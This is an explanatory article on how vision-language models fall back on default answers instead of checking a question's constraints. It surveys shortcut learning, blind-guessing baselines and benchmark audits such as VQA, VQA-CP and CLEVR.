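# Default answers in visual reasoning: how vision-language models guess instead of checking a question's constraints

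## What a default answer is and what checking a description requires

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Many questions about pictures identify one object by several conditions, or constraints, such as its size, colour, material and position. A reliable answer depends on finding the object that meets all of them. A model can also skip that search and give a default answer, which is still of the right type, such as a shape when the question asks for a shape. Default answers are often correct because models tend to fall back on common values, so they can go unnoticed in a test score.

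### From picture and question to answer

Most current vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network, the connector, converts those lists into tokens, the format a language model uses for pieces of text. The language model then processes the picture tokens and the question tokens as one sequence. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which each patch is 14 pixels wide and the connector merges every two-by-two block of patches into one token, so a picture of 560 by 560 pixels becomes 400 tokens. The widely used Qwen3-VL models have the same three parts and two-by-two merging, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

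The language model produces its answer one token at a time. With v for the picture tokens, x for the question tokens and y for the answer tokens, Shapourian and colleagues write the probability of a whole answer as a product:

P(y₀, …, yₙ | v, x) = P(y₀ | v, x) × P(y₁ | v, x, y₀) × … × P(yₙ | v, x, y₀, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the answer is a single token, only the first factor remains. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) describes the simplest setting, in which the most probable token becomes the answer. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers more probable. This objective contains no term for objects or constraints, so a network that finds the cylinder and a network that guesses "cylinder" can do equally well on a training example.

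The quantity in the formula is P(answer | image, question). A different quantity, P(answer | question), describes how likely each answer is when the picture is unknown. In a dataset, it is the share of questions of a given wording that have each answer. For a trained model, Shin (2026), in *BTS*, estimates it by deleting the picture tokens and running the same network on the question alone. Shin then compares the two with a log-ratio:

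log P(answer | image, question) − log P(answer | question)

Suppose a model gives "cylinder" a probability of 0.2 without the picture and 0.6 with it. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. A logarithm near zero means the picture barely changed the answer's probability, and a negative logarithm means the picture lowered it.

P(answer | question) is an average over all the pictures that might accompany the question, and Shin notes that the output without an image is only a proxy for that average. A blank image is a worse proxy because it is itself evidence that there is nothing to count. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), models given a blank image tended to answer counting questions with "0", which was correct for 0.1% of the questions.

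*Seeing is Believing* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers six models gave without images and found agreement below 80%. A fixed list of expected default answers will therefore misdescribe some models.

### Shortcuts and the three kinds of default

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the locations no longer matched the categories, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. Shape, location and the number of white pixels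 would all have separated the original pictures, so no test with that layout could show which rule the network used.

Giving a default answer is a shortcut on any test where the default is usually right. The fallback value can come from three places.

A *frequency default* is an answer that was common in training for that kind of question. Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, searched a large set of questions about photographs for simple rules that predict the answers. One rule gives "white" whenever the question contains the words "what", "color", "is" and "snow". It was right for 90.62% of the 95 training questions it covered, but it fails on a question about the colour of a pink snow suit.

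A *knowledge default* is an answer based on what is usually true of a familiar thing. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) added one leg to animals in pictures of birds and mammals and asked five models to count the legs. The models were right 2.12% of the time, although they had counted correctly on every unaltered picture in a preliminary check. Frequency and knowledge often lead to the same answer. For example, "white" is both a common answer about snow and its usual colour. The snow suit example distinguishes the two, because snow suits have no usual colour.

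A *scene-majority default* is an answer that matches the most common value in the picture, such as "cube" where most objects are cubes. The closest evidence comes from another test by Vo and colleagues, who drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell rose regularly from the edge to the centre, then changed one cell. The models were right about the changed cell 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Those errors came from the rest of the picture rather than from outside knowledge, but they are not quite a majority effect because the grids do not repeat a single value.

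A model that falls back on "the most common value" may name a value that is not the most common. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), twelve models counted the blocks of each colour in an object and, in a separate question, named the most common colours. The two answers agreed for only 21.6% of the objects, compared with 2.4% expected by chance.

The three kinds of default differ in whether they need the picture. A frequency default needs only the question, so it shows up in P(answer | question). A scene-majority default needs the picture, and a knowledge default may need it too if the question does not name the familiar thing. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal" and found almost no change in accuracy or in the share of answers that gave the usual count. The models still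 recognised the animal from the picture and gave its usual count.

A model can use the image to answer a question without checking the question's constraints. Dancette and colleagues found such a rule in their data: if the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket, answer "tennis". The rule was right for 98.05% of the matching training examples, but wrong for a question about the sports field in the background, which was a soccer field. About 90% of the roughly 1.12 million rules they extracted combined words with objects in the picture.

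### A scene with ten objects

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) is a synthetic test with computer-drawn cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials (shiny metal and matte rubber) and eight colours. A question about such objects can illustrate the difference between checking and guessing: "What shape is the small red metal thing left of the large blue cube?"

| No. | Object | Side of the blue cube | Constraint not met |
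|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | small red metal cylinder | left | none |
| 2 | small red rubber sphere | left | material |
| 3 | small green metal sphere | left | colour |
| 4 | large red metal sphere | left | size |
| 5 | small red metal sphere | right | position |
| 6 | large blue rubber cube | (reference object) | all four |
| 7, 8 | two large gray rubber cubes | left | size, colour, material |
| 9, 10 | two large gray rubber cubes | right | all four |

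Objects 2 to 5 are near matches: each meets every constraint but one. The scene holds five cubes, four spheres and one cylinder.

Johnson and colleagues represent each question as a short program that takes a list of the objects as input. The program for this question works as follows.

1. Start with all ten objects. Keep the large ones (4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10), then the blue ones (6), then the cubes (still 6).
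2. Confirm that exactly one object is left. This is the reference object.
3. Find everything to the left of object 6: objects 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8.
4. Keep the small ones: 1, 2 and 3.
5. Keep the red ones: 1 and 2.
6. Keep the metal ones: 1.
7. Confirm again that exactly one object is left, and read off its shape: cylinder.

Steps 4 to 6 can be done in any order, but skipping one leaves a near match in the set. Without the position, objects 1 and 5 would also both fit the description. Johnson and colleagues call a question ill-posed if its description fits several objects, and degenerate if a reference in it is unnecessary. This question is neither, and its only spare words are "large" and "cube", since the scene has just one blue object.

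The program determines the right answer, but it does not describe how a vision-language model works, because the model has no built-in list of objects and no separate filtering step.

### The routes to an answer

Checking every constraint gives "cylinder". If a model drops one constraint, the cylinder and one sphere remain, and a random choice gives "sphere" half the time. If it drops two, the cylinder and two spheres remain. If it drops all four, the whole scene remains, and the most common shape is the cube. A model can also apply every constraint but start from the wrong reference object. If gray cube 10 stands at the far right, object 5 is also "left of" that cube, and "sphere" becomes possible again.

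A binding error can also lead a model to answer "sphere". In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of information about a scene. The feature code lists the features present anywhere in the scene, such as red, metal and sphere. The object code lists which combinations of those features exist as objects. They define binding information as the information that a model's internal representation carries about the object code. The feature code is not enough to answer the question about the ten-object scene. If objects 1 and 5 swapped shapes, the small red metal object on the left would become the sphere. The scene would still contain the same features, but the right answer would change from "cylinder" to "sphere".

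In the original scene, a model might combine the red of object 2 with the metal of object 3 and report a small red metal sphere on the left, where none exists. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) defines a feature triplet as three objects in which one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. Objects 1, 2 and 3 form a triplet because the first two are red and the last two are spheres. Huang and colleagues cite the finding that descriptions of a scene become steadily less accurate as the number of such triplets rises. The near matches that expose a dropped constraint therefore also make binding errors more likely, and the answer "sphere" alone is not enough to determine which mistake the model made.

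Misperception, by contrast, means getting a single feature wrong, such as reading the cylinder as a sphere or matte rubber as metal. Asking about the objects one at a time can test for it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, note that a model may recognise individual triangles correctly and still miscount them. They printed a number on every shape in a picture without changing the shapes, the question or the answer. Counting accuracy rose by 6.0 to 17.5 percentage points across five models. The numbers did not reveal which shapes were triangles, so the gain suggests that many of the errors came from losing track of the objects rather than failing to see them. The remaining errors could still involve misperception.

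| Route | What happens | Answer in this scene |
|---|---|---|
| Full checking | The model applies every constraint | cylinder |
| Dropped constraint | The model ignores one or more constraints | cylinder or sphere; cube is possible only if it ignores size, colour and material together |
| Wrong reference object | The model searches left of another cube | cylinder or sphere |
| Binding error | The model joins features of different objects | often sphere |
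| Misperception | The model misreads a feature of one object | depends on the feature |
| Scene-majority default | The model names the most common shape | cube |
| Frequency default | The model names the shape most common in training | the same word in any scene |
| Knowledge default | The model states a usual fact | none available |

The last row is empty by design. Small red metal things have no usual shape, and this is one reason to use abstract objects.

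### Why the shapes must change roles

The answer "cube" is consistent with either a scene-majority default or a preference for the word "cube" whatever the picture contains. Zhou, Zheng and Zhao (2025) found evidence of such preferences in *TopoPerception*. They kept the question and its five options fixed and changed only the picture, which belonged to one of three equally common classes. On the easiest level, seven models scored between 12% and 33.33%. A model that gave the same valid option every time would score exactly 33.33%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models answered almost entirely from built-in preferences. On an unbalanced test, a model with such a preference can score well. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, one model reached 100% on a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout by always picking the third option.

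The remedy is to build three versions of the scene, with each shape as the target in one, the near matches in another and the majority in the third.

| Version | Target | Near matches | Majority | What "cube" means here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cylinder | spheres | cubes | majority shape |
| B | sphere | cubes | cylinders | near-match shape |
| C | cube | cylinders | spheres | right answer |

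A model that always answers "cube" gives the majority shape in only one of the three versions, while a scene-majority default changes from "cube" to "cylinder" to "sphere". However, the reference object also has the majority shape, so the question contains the word "cube" in version A and "cylinder" in version B. A model that merely repeats the shape word from the question would therefore look like a scene-majority default. Asking about "the large blue thing" removes this confound and still identifies the object, since only one object is blue. This makes the question identical in all three versions, and a frequency default also stays constant. With this wording, rotating the majority shape separates scene-majority defaults from constant answers, but it cannot show whether a constant answer comes from the training questions or from some other preference for the word.

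### Wrong defaults and lucky ones

In version C, the model that always answers "cube" is right without having checked anything, and its answer counts toward accuracy as much as a fully checked one. A model that checks 70% of its questions and guesses the rest with a one-in-three chance of success will score 80% on average. So will a model that checks 60% and guesses the rest with a one-in-two chance.

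Models often answer ordinary test questions correctly because their default answer happens to be right. Ma and colleagues found that models could correctly answer over 15% of the items in existing benchmarks without any image, even though those benchmarks were designed so that the picture would contradict the expected answer. Some of these correct answers were due to chance, and some came from hints in the wording. In other cases, the answer that was meant to be surprising was already the model's default.

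A default answer based on prior knowledge is correct by luck whenever the picture is normal. Alzahrani and colleagues gave 16 models pairs of pictures, one with the usual number of some part and one with an altered number. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the usual pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of the errors on altered pictures repeated the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the usual pictures, at 96.9%, but reached only 47.5% on the altered ones, below two open-weight models that had scored lower on the usual set. Its correct answers on the usual pictures must have included many that it would have given whether or not the picture showed the usual count. Estimating how many requires further measurements, such as removing or changing the image.

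## Dataset audits: how far guessing goes without looking

A dataset audit measures how many questions a guesser could answer correctly without seeing the images. Other scores on the test are only meaningful when compared with that figure. If blind guessing scores 50%, a model that scores 58% may be getting most of its correct answers from defaults.

### Three ways of guessing

The simplest way to guess is to give the same answer to every question, and the resulting score is the best-constant baseline. Sorting questions into types by their opening words, such as "How many" or "What sport is", and giving each type its own most frequent answer can raise the score. A guess based on the whole question is better still, and researchers usually obtain it by training a model on questions and answers without the pictures. Any score reached from the question alone, whether from its type or its full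 wording, is a blind baseline.

With a for an answer, t for a question type and q for a full question, the highest scores these guessers can expect are:

- the same answer throughout: the largest P(a)
- one answer per type: the sum over all types of P(t) × the largest P(a | t)
- one answer per question: the sum over all questions of P(q) × the largest P(a | q)

A guesser can always ignore extra information, so the scores never fall from one line to the next. A trained model approximates the last line, because it estimates the frequencies from a limited number of examples.

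Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, made all three measurements on a dataset of about 614,000 questions that people had written about photographs.

| Guesser or model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 29.66% |
| Most popular answer for the question type | 37.54% |
| Network trained on questions alone | 50.39% |
| Similar network with questions and images | 57.75% |

Seeing the picture raised the network's score by just over seven points. People scored 83.30% with the picture. Without it, they scored 40.81%, almost ten points below the network's score without the picture. The network probably did better than people here because its training data showed which answers were common in this dataset, which is hard to guess from common sense.

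### Why the answers to each question must vary

Making all answers equally common does not stop a guesser who reads the question. Suppose a test has two kinds of yes/no question in equal numbers, and "yes" is right for 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Over the whole test, "yes" and "no" are equally common, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. But answering "yes" to the first kind and "no" to the second scores 90%, because P(answer | question) is still unbalanced.

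*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) showed that the opening words of a question in the VQA dataset often made its answer easy to guess. "Yes" was right for 98% of questions starting with "Is there a clock", and "no" for 69% of those starting with "Is the man standing". "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the "What sport is" questions, and "2" to 39% of the "How many" questions. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%. This was partly because the people who wrote the questions were looking at the picture, and they rarely asked about a clock tower unless there was one.

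### Paired pictures

Goyal and colleagues therefore balanced the dataset. For each question and picture, they showed a worker the 24 most similar pictures in the collection and asked for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. The result, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million question-picture pairs. A model that ignores the picture must give the same answer for the original picture and the new one, so it can be right about only one of them.

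The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable picture for 22% of the questions, often because the usual answer had few exceptions, as with the colour of a banana. In about 9% of cases, the majority answer for the new picture was the same as for the old one.

Goyal and colleagues then tested models trained on the original, unbalanced data. The best of them, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 60.36% on the original questions to 54.22% on the balanced ones. A blind network fell by a similar amount, from 48.21% to 41.40%. The winner's lead over the blind network hardly changed (12.15 points before, 12.82 after), which suggests that the winner lost mainly points it had gained by guessing. Training on the full balanced set brought it back to 59.14% and widened the lead to about 16 points.

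Scoring by pair is much stricter than scoring by question. Another model trained on the unbalanced data scored 50.31% on the balanced questions, but it was right about both pictures in only 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 59.9%. After training on balanced data, it was right about both in 17.7% of pairs and gave the same answer to both in 49.4%.

### Changing the frequencies between training and test

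In VQA v2, the answers that are common in training are still common in the test, so learning them still raises a model's score. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, removed that advantage by redistributing the existing questions. They grouped the questions by type and answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or the test. For example, "What color is the" questions with the answer "white" might all go into training, and those with the answer "black" into the test. They chose which groups went where so that nearly all the words and answers in the test appeared somewhere in training. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

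| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most popular training answer for the question type | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Network trained on questions alone | 43.01% | 15.95% |
| Similar network with images | 51.61% | 19.73% |
| Winner of the 2016 challenge | 59.71% | 36.33% |

The guesser in the top row would score zero if the people who supplied the reference answers always agreed. On yes/no questions, the challenge winner fell from 77.91% to 41.01%, which is worse than a coin toss. Difficulty in seeing alone would not push a model below chance, so the answer frequencies in the training data must have biased it towards the wrong answer. The result is harder to interpret on other questions, because a model that has never seen "black" as an answer to "What color is the" lacks practice with that combination as well as having a preference for "white".

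### Methods that learned to turn the frequencies round

Scores on VQA-CP rose quickly as researchers designed training methods for it. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, objected that many of these methods exploited how the dataset was built. Because each group of questions was put in either the training set or the test set, answers that were common in training were usually rare in the test, and vice versa. A method could score higher just by avoiding the common training answers.

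One simple guesser uses only the opening words of the question, which indicate its type, and not the picture. It counts how often each answer occurred in training for that type, then picks an answer at random, weighting each by the inverse of its frequency. If "yes" made up 80% of the training answers and "no" 20%, the weights are 1/0.8 and 1/0.2, so the guesser answers "no" four times out of five. It scored 83.25% on the yes/no questions in the test and 49.30% on the number questions, higher than every published method it was compared with. It scored 0.02% on all remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for such guessing to work.

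Teney and colleagues also took an ordinary trained model and removed its top answer to every question. Its yes/no accuracy rose from 42.98% to 82.44% on the VQA-CP test, but fell from 79.45% to 44.12% on questions held out from the training data, where the answer frequencies were the same as in training.

Two habits had hidden this problem. VQA-CP had no separate validation set, so researchers often chose their settings by test score. They also measured ordinary performance on a second copy of the model, retrained on VQA v2, where answers are more evenly distributed and reversing them does less damage. Teney and colleagues recommended testing the same model on both kinds of data, focusing on questions whose answers are not "yes", "no" or a number, and designing future tests around several kinds of shortcut.

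Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, followed much of this advice in VQA-VS. They left the training frequencies as they were and built the difficult tests from rare answers. The procedure sorts questions into groups by some feature, such as the keyword "banana", and looks for groups with lopsided answers. The measure is the entropy of the answers divided by its maximum:

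−Σ p(a) log p(a) / log M

Here M is the number of different answers in the group. The value is 1 when all answers are equally common. Si and colleagues treated a group as lopsided if its value was below 0.9. A group with 90 "yellow" and 10 "green" answers has a value of about 0.47. An answer counts as rare if it occurs less than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. The two answers in this group occur 50 times on average, so the ten "green" questions go into the difficult test.

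VQA-VS has nine difficult tests, each made of questions whose answers are rare for a particular kind of feature, such as the question type, a keyword, an object in the picture or a combination of these. UpDown, a standard model of the time, scored 65.20% on the ordinary test, 32.43% on answers that were rare for the question type and 33.39% on answers that were rare for the main object in the picture. A method called LMH had raised UpDown's score on an earlier dataset, VQA-CP, from 41.57% to 52.01%. On VQA-VS, it slightly lowered the average over the nine difficult tests, from 46.80% to 45.85%, and cut the ordinary score to 56.89%. This supports the objection that the earlier gains depended on how VQA-CP was built.

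Training data contains fewer examples of rare answers, so a low score on them does not measure guessing alone. Si and colleagues found that accuracy on rare answers fell when they raised the share of common-answer examples in training and kept the total fixed. That change strengthens the shortcut but also removes rare-answer examples, so the experiment does not separate the two causes.

### Shortcuts that use the picture

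Blind baselines miss any shortcut that needs the picture, such as the rule that links a racket to "tennis". Dancette and colleagues searched for such rules by listing, for each training example, the words in the question, the objects that an automatic detector found in the picture, and the answer. An algorithm then looked for recurring combinations. A combination became a rule if it covered at least about eight training examples and its answer was right for at least 30% of them. The rules ignore word order and the positions of objects, so they cannot check a constraint such as "left of the cube".

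Dancette and colleagues combined about 116,000 of the rules into a simple voting system. It answered 42.26% of the VQA v2 validation questions correctly, almost as many as a network trained on questions alone. They then split the validation set into questions that every applicable rule gets wrong and questions that at least one gets right.

| Model | All questions | Every rule fails | Some rule works |
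|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 42.26% | 0.00% | 61.13% |
| Questions alone | 44.12% | 11.59% | 58.61% |
| UpDown | 63.52% | 33.91% | 76.69% |
| ViLBERT | 67.77% | 39.24% | 80.50% |

UpDown and ViLBERT scored more than 28 points lower on the questions where the rules fail than they did overall. Some of that gap may exist because those questions are harder. Even so, the split revealed differences that don't show in overall scores. BLOCK beat UpDown by 0.37 points overall but scored a point lower where the rules fail, so its whole advantage came from the easier questions. Methods that had gained 5 to 20 points on VQA-CP gained at most half a point on these counterexamples.

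Dancette and colleagues also compared individual rules with the models' answers. One rule predicts "skateboarding" when the question contains "sport", "this" and "what" and the picture contains a skateboard. It applied to 31 validation questions, and UpDown and ViLBERT gave its answer to all of them, including the four for which it was wrong. This is closer to evidence about the models themselves, but the rule is among the best matches from more than a million, and a few perfect matches on small samples could arise by chance.

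### Captions that give the answer away

Tests of word order and of matching features to objects have a similar weakness. In many of them, a model sees a picture and must pick the true caption over one or more altered ones. One pair in the ARO benchmark is "the wood floor and the black bag" and "the black floor and the wood bag". The pair is meant to test whether a model matches each feature to the right object, but few bags are made of wood, so a reader can pick the true caption without the picture.

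In *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-2, a small language model that receives no images. They averaged the negative log-probability of each caption's words and chose the caption with the lowest average, which is the most natural one by GPT-2's estimate. They compared this method with models such as CLIP, which score how well a caption fits a picture instead of writing an answer.

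| Part of ARO | GPT-2, no image | CLIP | Best image model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order, COCO captions | 95.28% | 47.73% | 47.73% |
| Relations between objects | 85.07% | 59.79% | 60.01% |
| Attributes of objects | 76.57% | 61.35% | 88.56% |

No image model beat the text-only guesser except on attributes. *SugarCrepe* (2023) addressed the problem by using ChatGPT to rewrite the false captions so that they were sensible and fluent, then filtering out remaining biases. Text-only models then ranked last. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 such benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, and found biases in most. Rules as simple as comparing caption lengths performed about as well as CLIP models.

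### Training on the test set

Most of these baselines learn from training data, or from text in general, and can miss patterns specific to one test. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for such patterns in the test itself. VQA-CP was meant to expose models that had learned shortcuts from biased training data, whereas Brown and colleagues examine whether such shortcuts would improve a model's score on the test.

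1. Split the test questions into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the text and correct answers of four parts, without any pictures.
3. Let it answer the questions in the remaining part, and record the probability it gives to each correct answer.
4. Repeat with a different part held out, until the model has answered every question.

The accuracy over all five rounds estimates how much of the test can be solved without looking. The recorded probability is the bias score s(x) of question x. A high score means the other questions in the test were enough to predict the answer to x. The model never trains on the question it is answering, so it cannot succeed by memorising it.

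Brown and colleagues applied the method to four benchmarks. Two have questions generated from templates: CV-Bench, which uses pictures, and VSI-Bench, which uses videos of rooms. The other two, MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, and VideoMME, which uses videos, have questions written by people or language models.

| Benchmark | Gain (points) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
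| CV-Bench | 33.3 | 40.1% | 73.4% |
| VSI-Bench | 31.4 | 25.0% | 56.4% |
| MMMU | 8.6 | 34.9% | 43.5% |
| VideoMME | 6.4 | 35.3% | 41.7% |

Without images, the language model initially scored below 43.1% on CV-Bench, the score from always giving the most frequent answer. After fine-tuning, it answered almost three quarters of the questions correctly, still without images. A low score without images from a model that hasn't been fine-tuned is therefore weak evidence that a benchmark requires looking at the images.

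To find out where the patterns come from, Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on features such as the objects named in a question and their average size. For VSI-Bench questions about an object's size, the forest relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object. Dishwashers in the dataset measured 90 cm on average, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can get close to the answer from the word "dishwasher" alone. More than half of the answers to the counting questions were three or fewer, so "2" is a good guess.

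A vision-language model can pick up such patterns quickly. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from the VSI-Bench templates and other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7% to 57.1%, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9% to 44.7%. The model thus gained almost as much from text alone, although this does not prove that it improved in the same way when it had the video.

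Brown and colleagues also used the bias scores to repair VSI-Bench. They removed a batch of high-scoring questions, recomputed the scores and repeated the process, because removing one pattern can make another more useful for guessing. This cut the test from 3,056 questions to 2,119, with the heaviest losses among counting questions. On the reduced test, the fine-tuned model scored 48.7% with video and 32.0% without, widening the gap from 12.4 to 16.7 points. For the model before fine-tuning, the gap barely changed, from 10.8 to 11.0 points. Some of the fall in blind accuracy is a direct result of deleting the questions that are easiest to guess. Pruning also discards questions that a model could have answered by looking. For example, the size of a normal dishwasher is easy to guess, but a model could still measure it from the video.

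### Reading an audit of a current test

Large language models can answer test questions using knowledge that the early blind networks lacked. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five recent models, given only the text, averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The way a test is built can also leave hints, as in benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given only the question text, perfectly separated the two kinds in one such set, whose designers had made questions unanswerable by deleting options or using standard phrases.

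Some questions about several pictures can also be answered by looking at just one of them. In an audit of 32,688 such items from 19 benchmarks, *ASTERISM* (2026) found that 3.0% could be answered from the question alone and another 21.2% from a single picture. A test can therefore have a low blind baseline and still not require the comparison it is supposed to measure.

Raw audit figures can also exaggerate the problem. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models with and without images on MMStar, a benchmark whose designers had filtered out questions that models could solve without the image. The models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image on 20.2% of the questions. When the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions, so that any ties were accidental, 17.0% still tied. Only the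 3.2-point difference needs another explanation. All three models were wrong both with and without the image on 164 of the 303 tied questions, and all three were right without it on only 26.

### From a guessable test to a guessing model

A high blind baseline shows that a model could have guessed, but a model that sees the picture may still use it. The same issue arises in text-only tasks that test whether one sentence implies a second, where classifiers can often guess the label from the second sentence alone. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples where such guessing worked and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input often changed their answers to match, even though their training data contained the same hints. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to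 Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on such hints, depending on the task and the data.

Wu and colleagues found that misleading wording lowers some image models' scores much more than others'. They looked at the roughly 15% of ARO items where language models prefer a false caption, so guessing from the wording gives the wrong answer. On the attribute questions, CLIP scored 61.35% overall and 57.92% on these hard items, a small drop for a test so easy to guess from text. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on captions with swapped words, scored 74.90% overall but only 61.66% on the hard items. Ordinary fine-tuning without the swapped captions gave 63.17% and 60.43%. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the swapped captions added almost 12 points to the overall score but little more than one point on the hard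 items.

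## CLEVR and the shortcuts its balanced questions leave open

The people who wrote questions about photographs also determined how often each answer was correct, and researchers could only fix the imbalance afterwards. Software generated both the pictures and the questions in CLEVR, so its designers could choose these frequencies. They made the answers to most kinds of question almost equally common. A model therefore gains much less by guessing from the question alone, but it can still do well by combining the question with a cursory look at the picture.

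### Building the scenes and questions

Johnson and colleagues generated 100,000 pictures and about a million questions. Each picture shows three to ten objects with random shapes, sizes, materials, colours and positions. Every object is at least partly visible, and small gaps between the objects' centres in the picture make "left of" less ambiguous. The picture contains all the information needed for the answer, so common sense and defaults based on world knowledge don't help.

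Each question starts as a program like the one for the ten-object scene. That program used five functions: *scene* (start with all the objects), *filter* (keep those with a given attribute), *unique* (confirm that only one is left), *relate* (find everything on one side of it) and *query* (read off an attribute).

Other functions count objects, check whether any exist, compare two attributes or numbers, find objects that share an attribute, or combine two sets with "and" or "or".

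The programs come from 90 question families. Each family has one program template with empty slots and, on average, four ways to word the question. The template behind "How many red things are there?" has slots for a colour and a material. Leaving the material slot empty removes the material filter from the program and the material word from the question.

Most ways of filling the slots produce questions that are ill-posed (several objects fit) or degenerate (a reference is unnecessary). The generator therefore fills the slots one at a time and uses the scene to rule out early any choice that can't lead to a valid question. For example, it skips "to the right of the sphere" in a scene without spheres. It then discards some of the valid questions so that the possible answers in each family are about equally common.

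### What the question alone still gives away

Johnson and colleagues measured two blind baselines, one based on the question type and one on the full question.

| Question asks for | Most frequent answer for the type | Network without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Size or material | about 50% | about 50% |
| Colour | about 12.5% | about 12.5% |
| Shape | about 33% | about 33% |
| Whether two objects share an attribute | about 50% | about 50% |
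| Whether an object exists | 50% | 60% |
| A count | 35% | 42% |

The scores in the first four rows are what random guessing would give. On existence questions, "yes" and "no" are equally common, but the network scored ten points above chance. Johnson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that questions with more filter words are more likely to have the answer "no".

In a random scene of ten objects, the chance of at least one red object is 74%, but it falls to 35% for a red cube and 19% for a large red cube. The generator balances "yes" and "no" over a whole family of questions, which includes both short and long descriptions. A network can therefore gain accuracy by answering "yes" to the short ones and "no" to the long ones. The same pattern may help with comparisons such as "Are there fewer cubes than red things?", since longer descriptions tend to fit fewer objects.

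Counting questions were harder to balance. A scene has at most ten objects and a description usually matches only some of them, so high counts are rare. The generator could make the answer frequencies more even, but not equal.

The best image model in the study used spatial attention, which gives more weight to some parts of the picture than to others. It scored 52% on counting, only ten points above the network that was given no pictures. When asked whether two objects shared an attribute, every model scored about 50%, which is no better than guessing without the picture.

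### The effective question

A question may need its full description to identify an object, yet be easy to answer correctly without it. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" The scene has a large brown cube at the back, a gray cylinder in the middle and a small brown cube in front. The question is not degenerate, because there are two cubes and only the rest of the description picks one out. But both cubes are brown, so a model can answer correctly using either one.

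The effective question is the shortest pruned version that still gives the same answer for that scene. To find it, Johnson and colleagues remove functions from the start of the program and apply the next remaining function to the whole scene. Several objects may now fit, so they let the functions handle more than one. The *unique* function passes on whatever it receives, *relate* finds everything behind any of those objects, and *query* returns every colour it finds.

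| Part of the question removed | Objects left at the end | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | large cube | brown |
| "cylinder" (leaving "the cube behind something") | large cube | brown |
| "behind the cylinder" | both cubes | brown |
| "cube" as well | all three objects | brown and gray |

The last row has two colours, so the pruning has gone too far. The effective question is "What color is the cube?" Johnson and colleagues measure a question's size by the number of functions in its program. The full question has seven (*scene*, *filter*, *unique*, *relate*, *filter*, *unique*, *query*), and the effective one has four.

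They then compared accuracy with both sizes on questions that ask for an attribute. Accuracy showed no relation to actual size, but every model made more errors as effective size increased. On questions that ask for an object with the same attribute as another, accuracy stayed level or rose with actual size and fell with effective size.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty with long chains of reasoning. Lucky answers are another possible explanation, because a model that ignores half the description still gets the right answer when the effective question is short but is more likely to be wrong when it is long. The two explanations can both be true, and a curve of accuracy against effective size doesn't separate them. The curve does show that a long question isn't necessarily hard.

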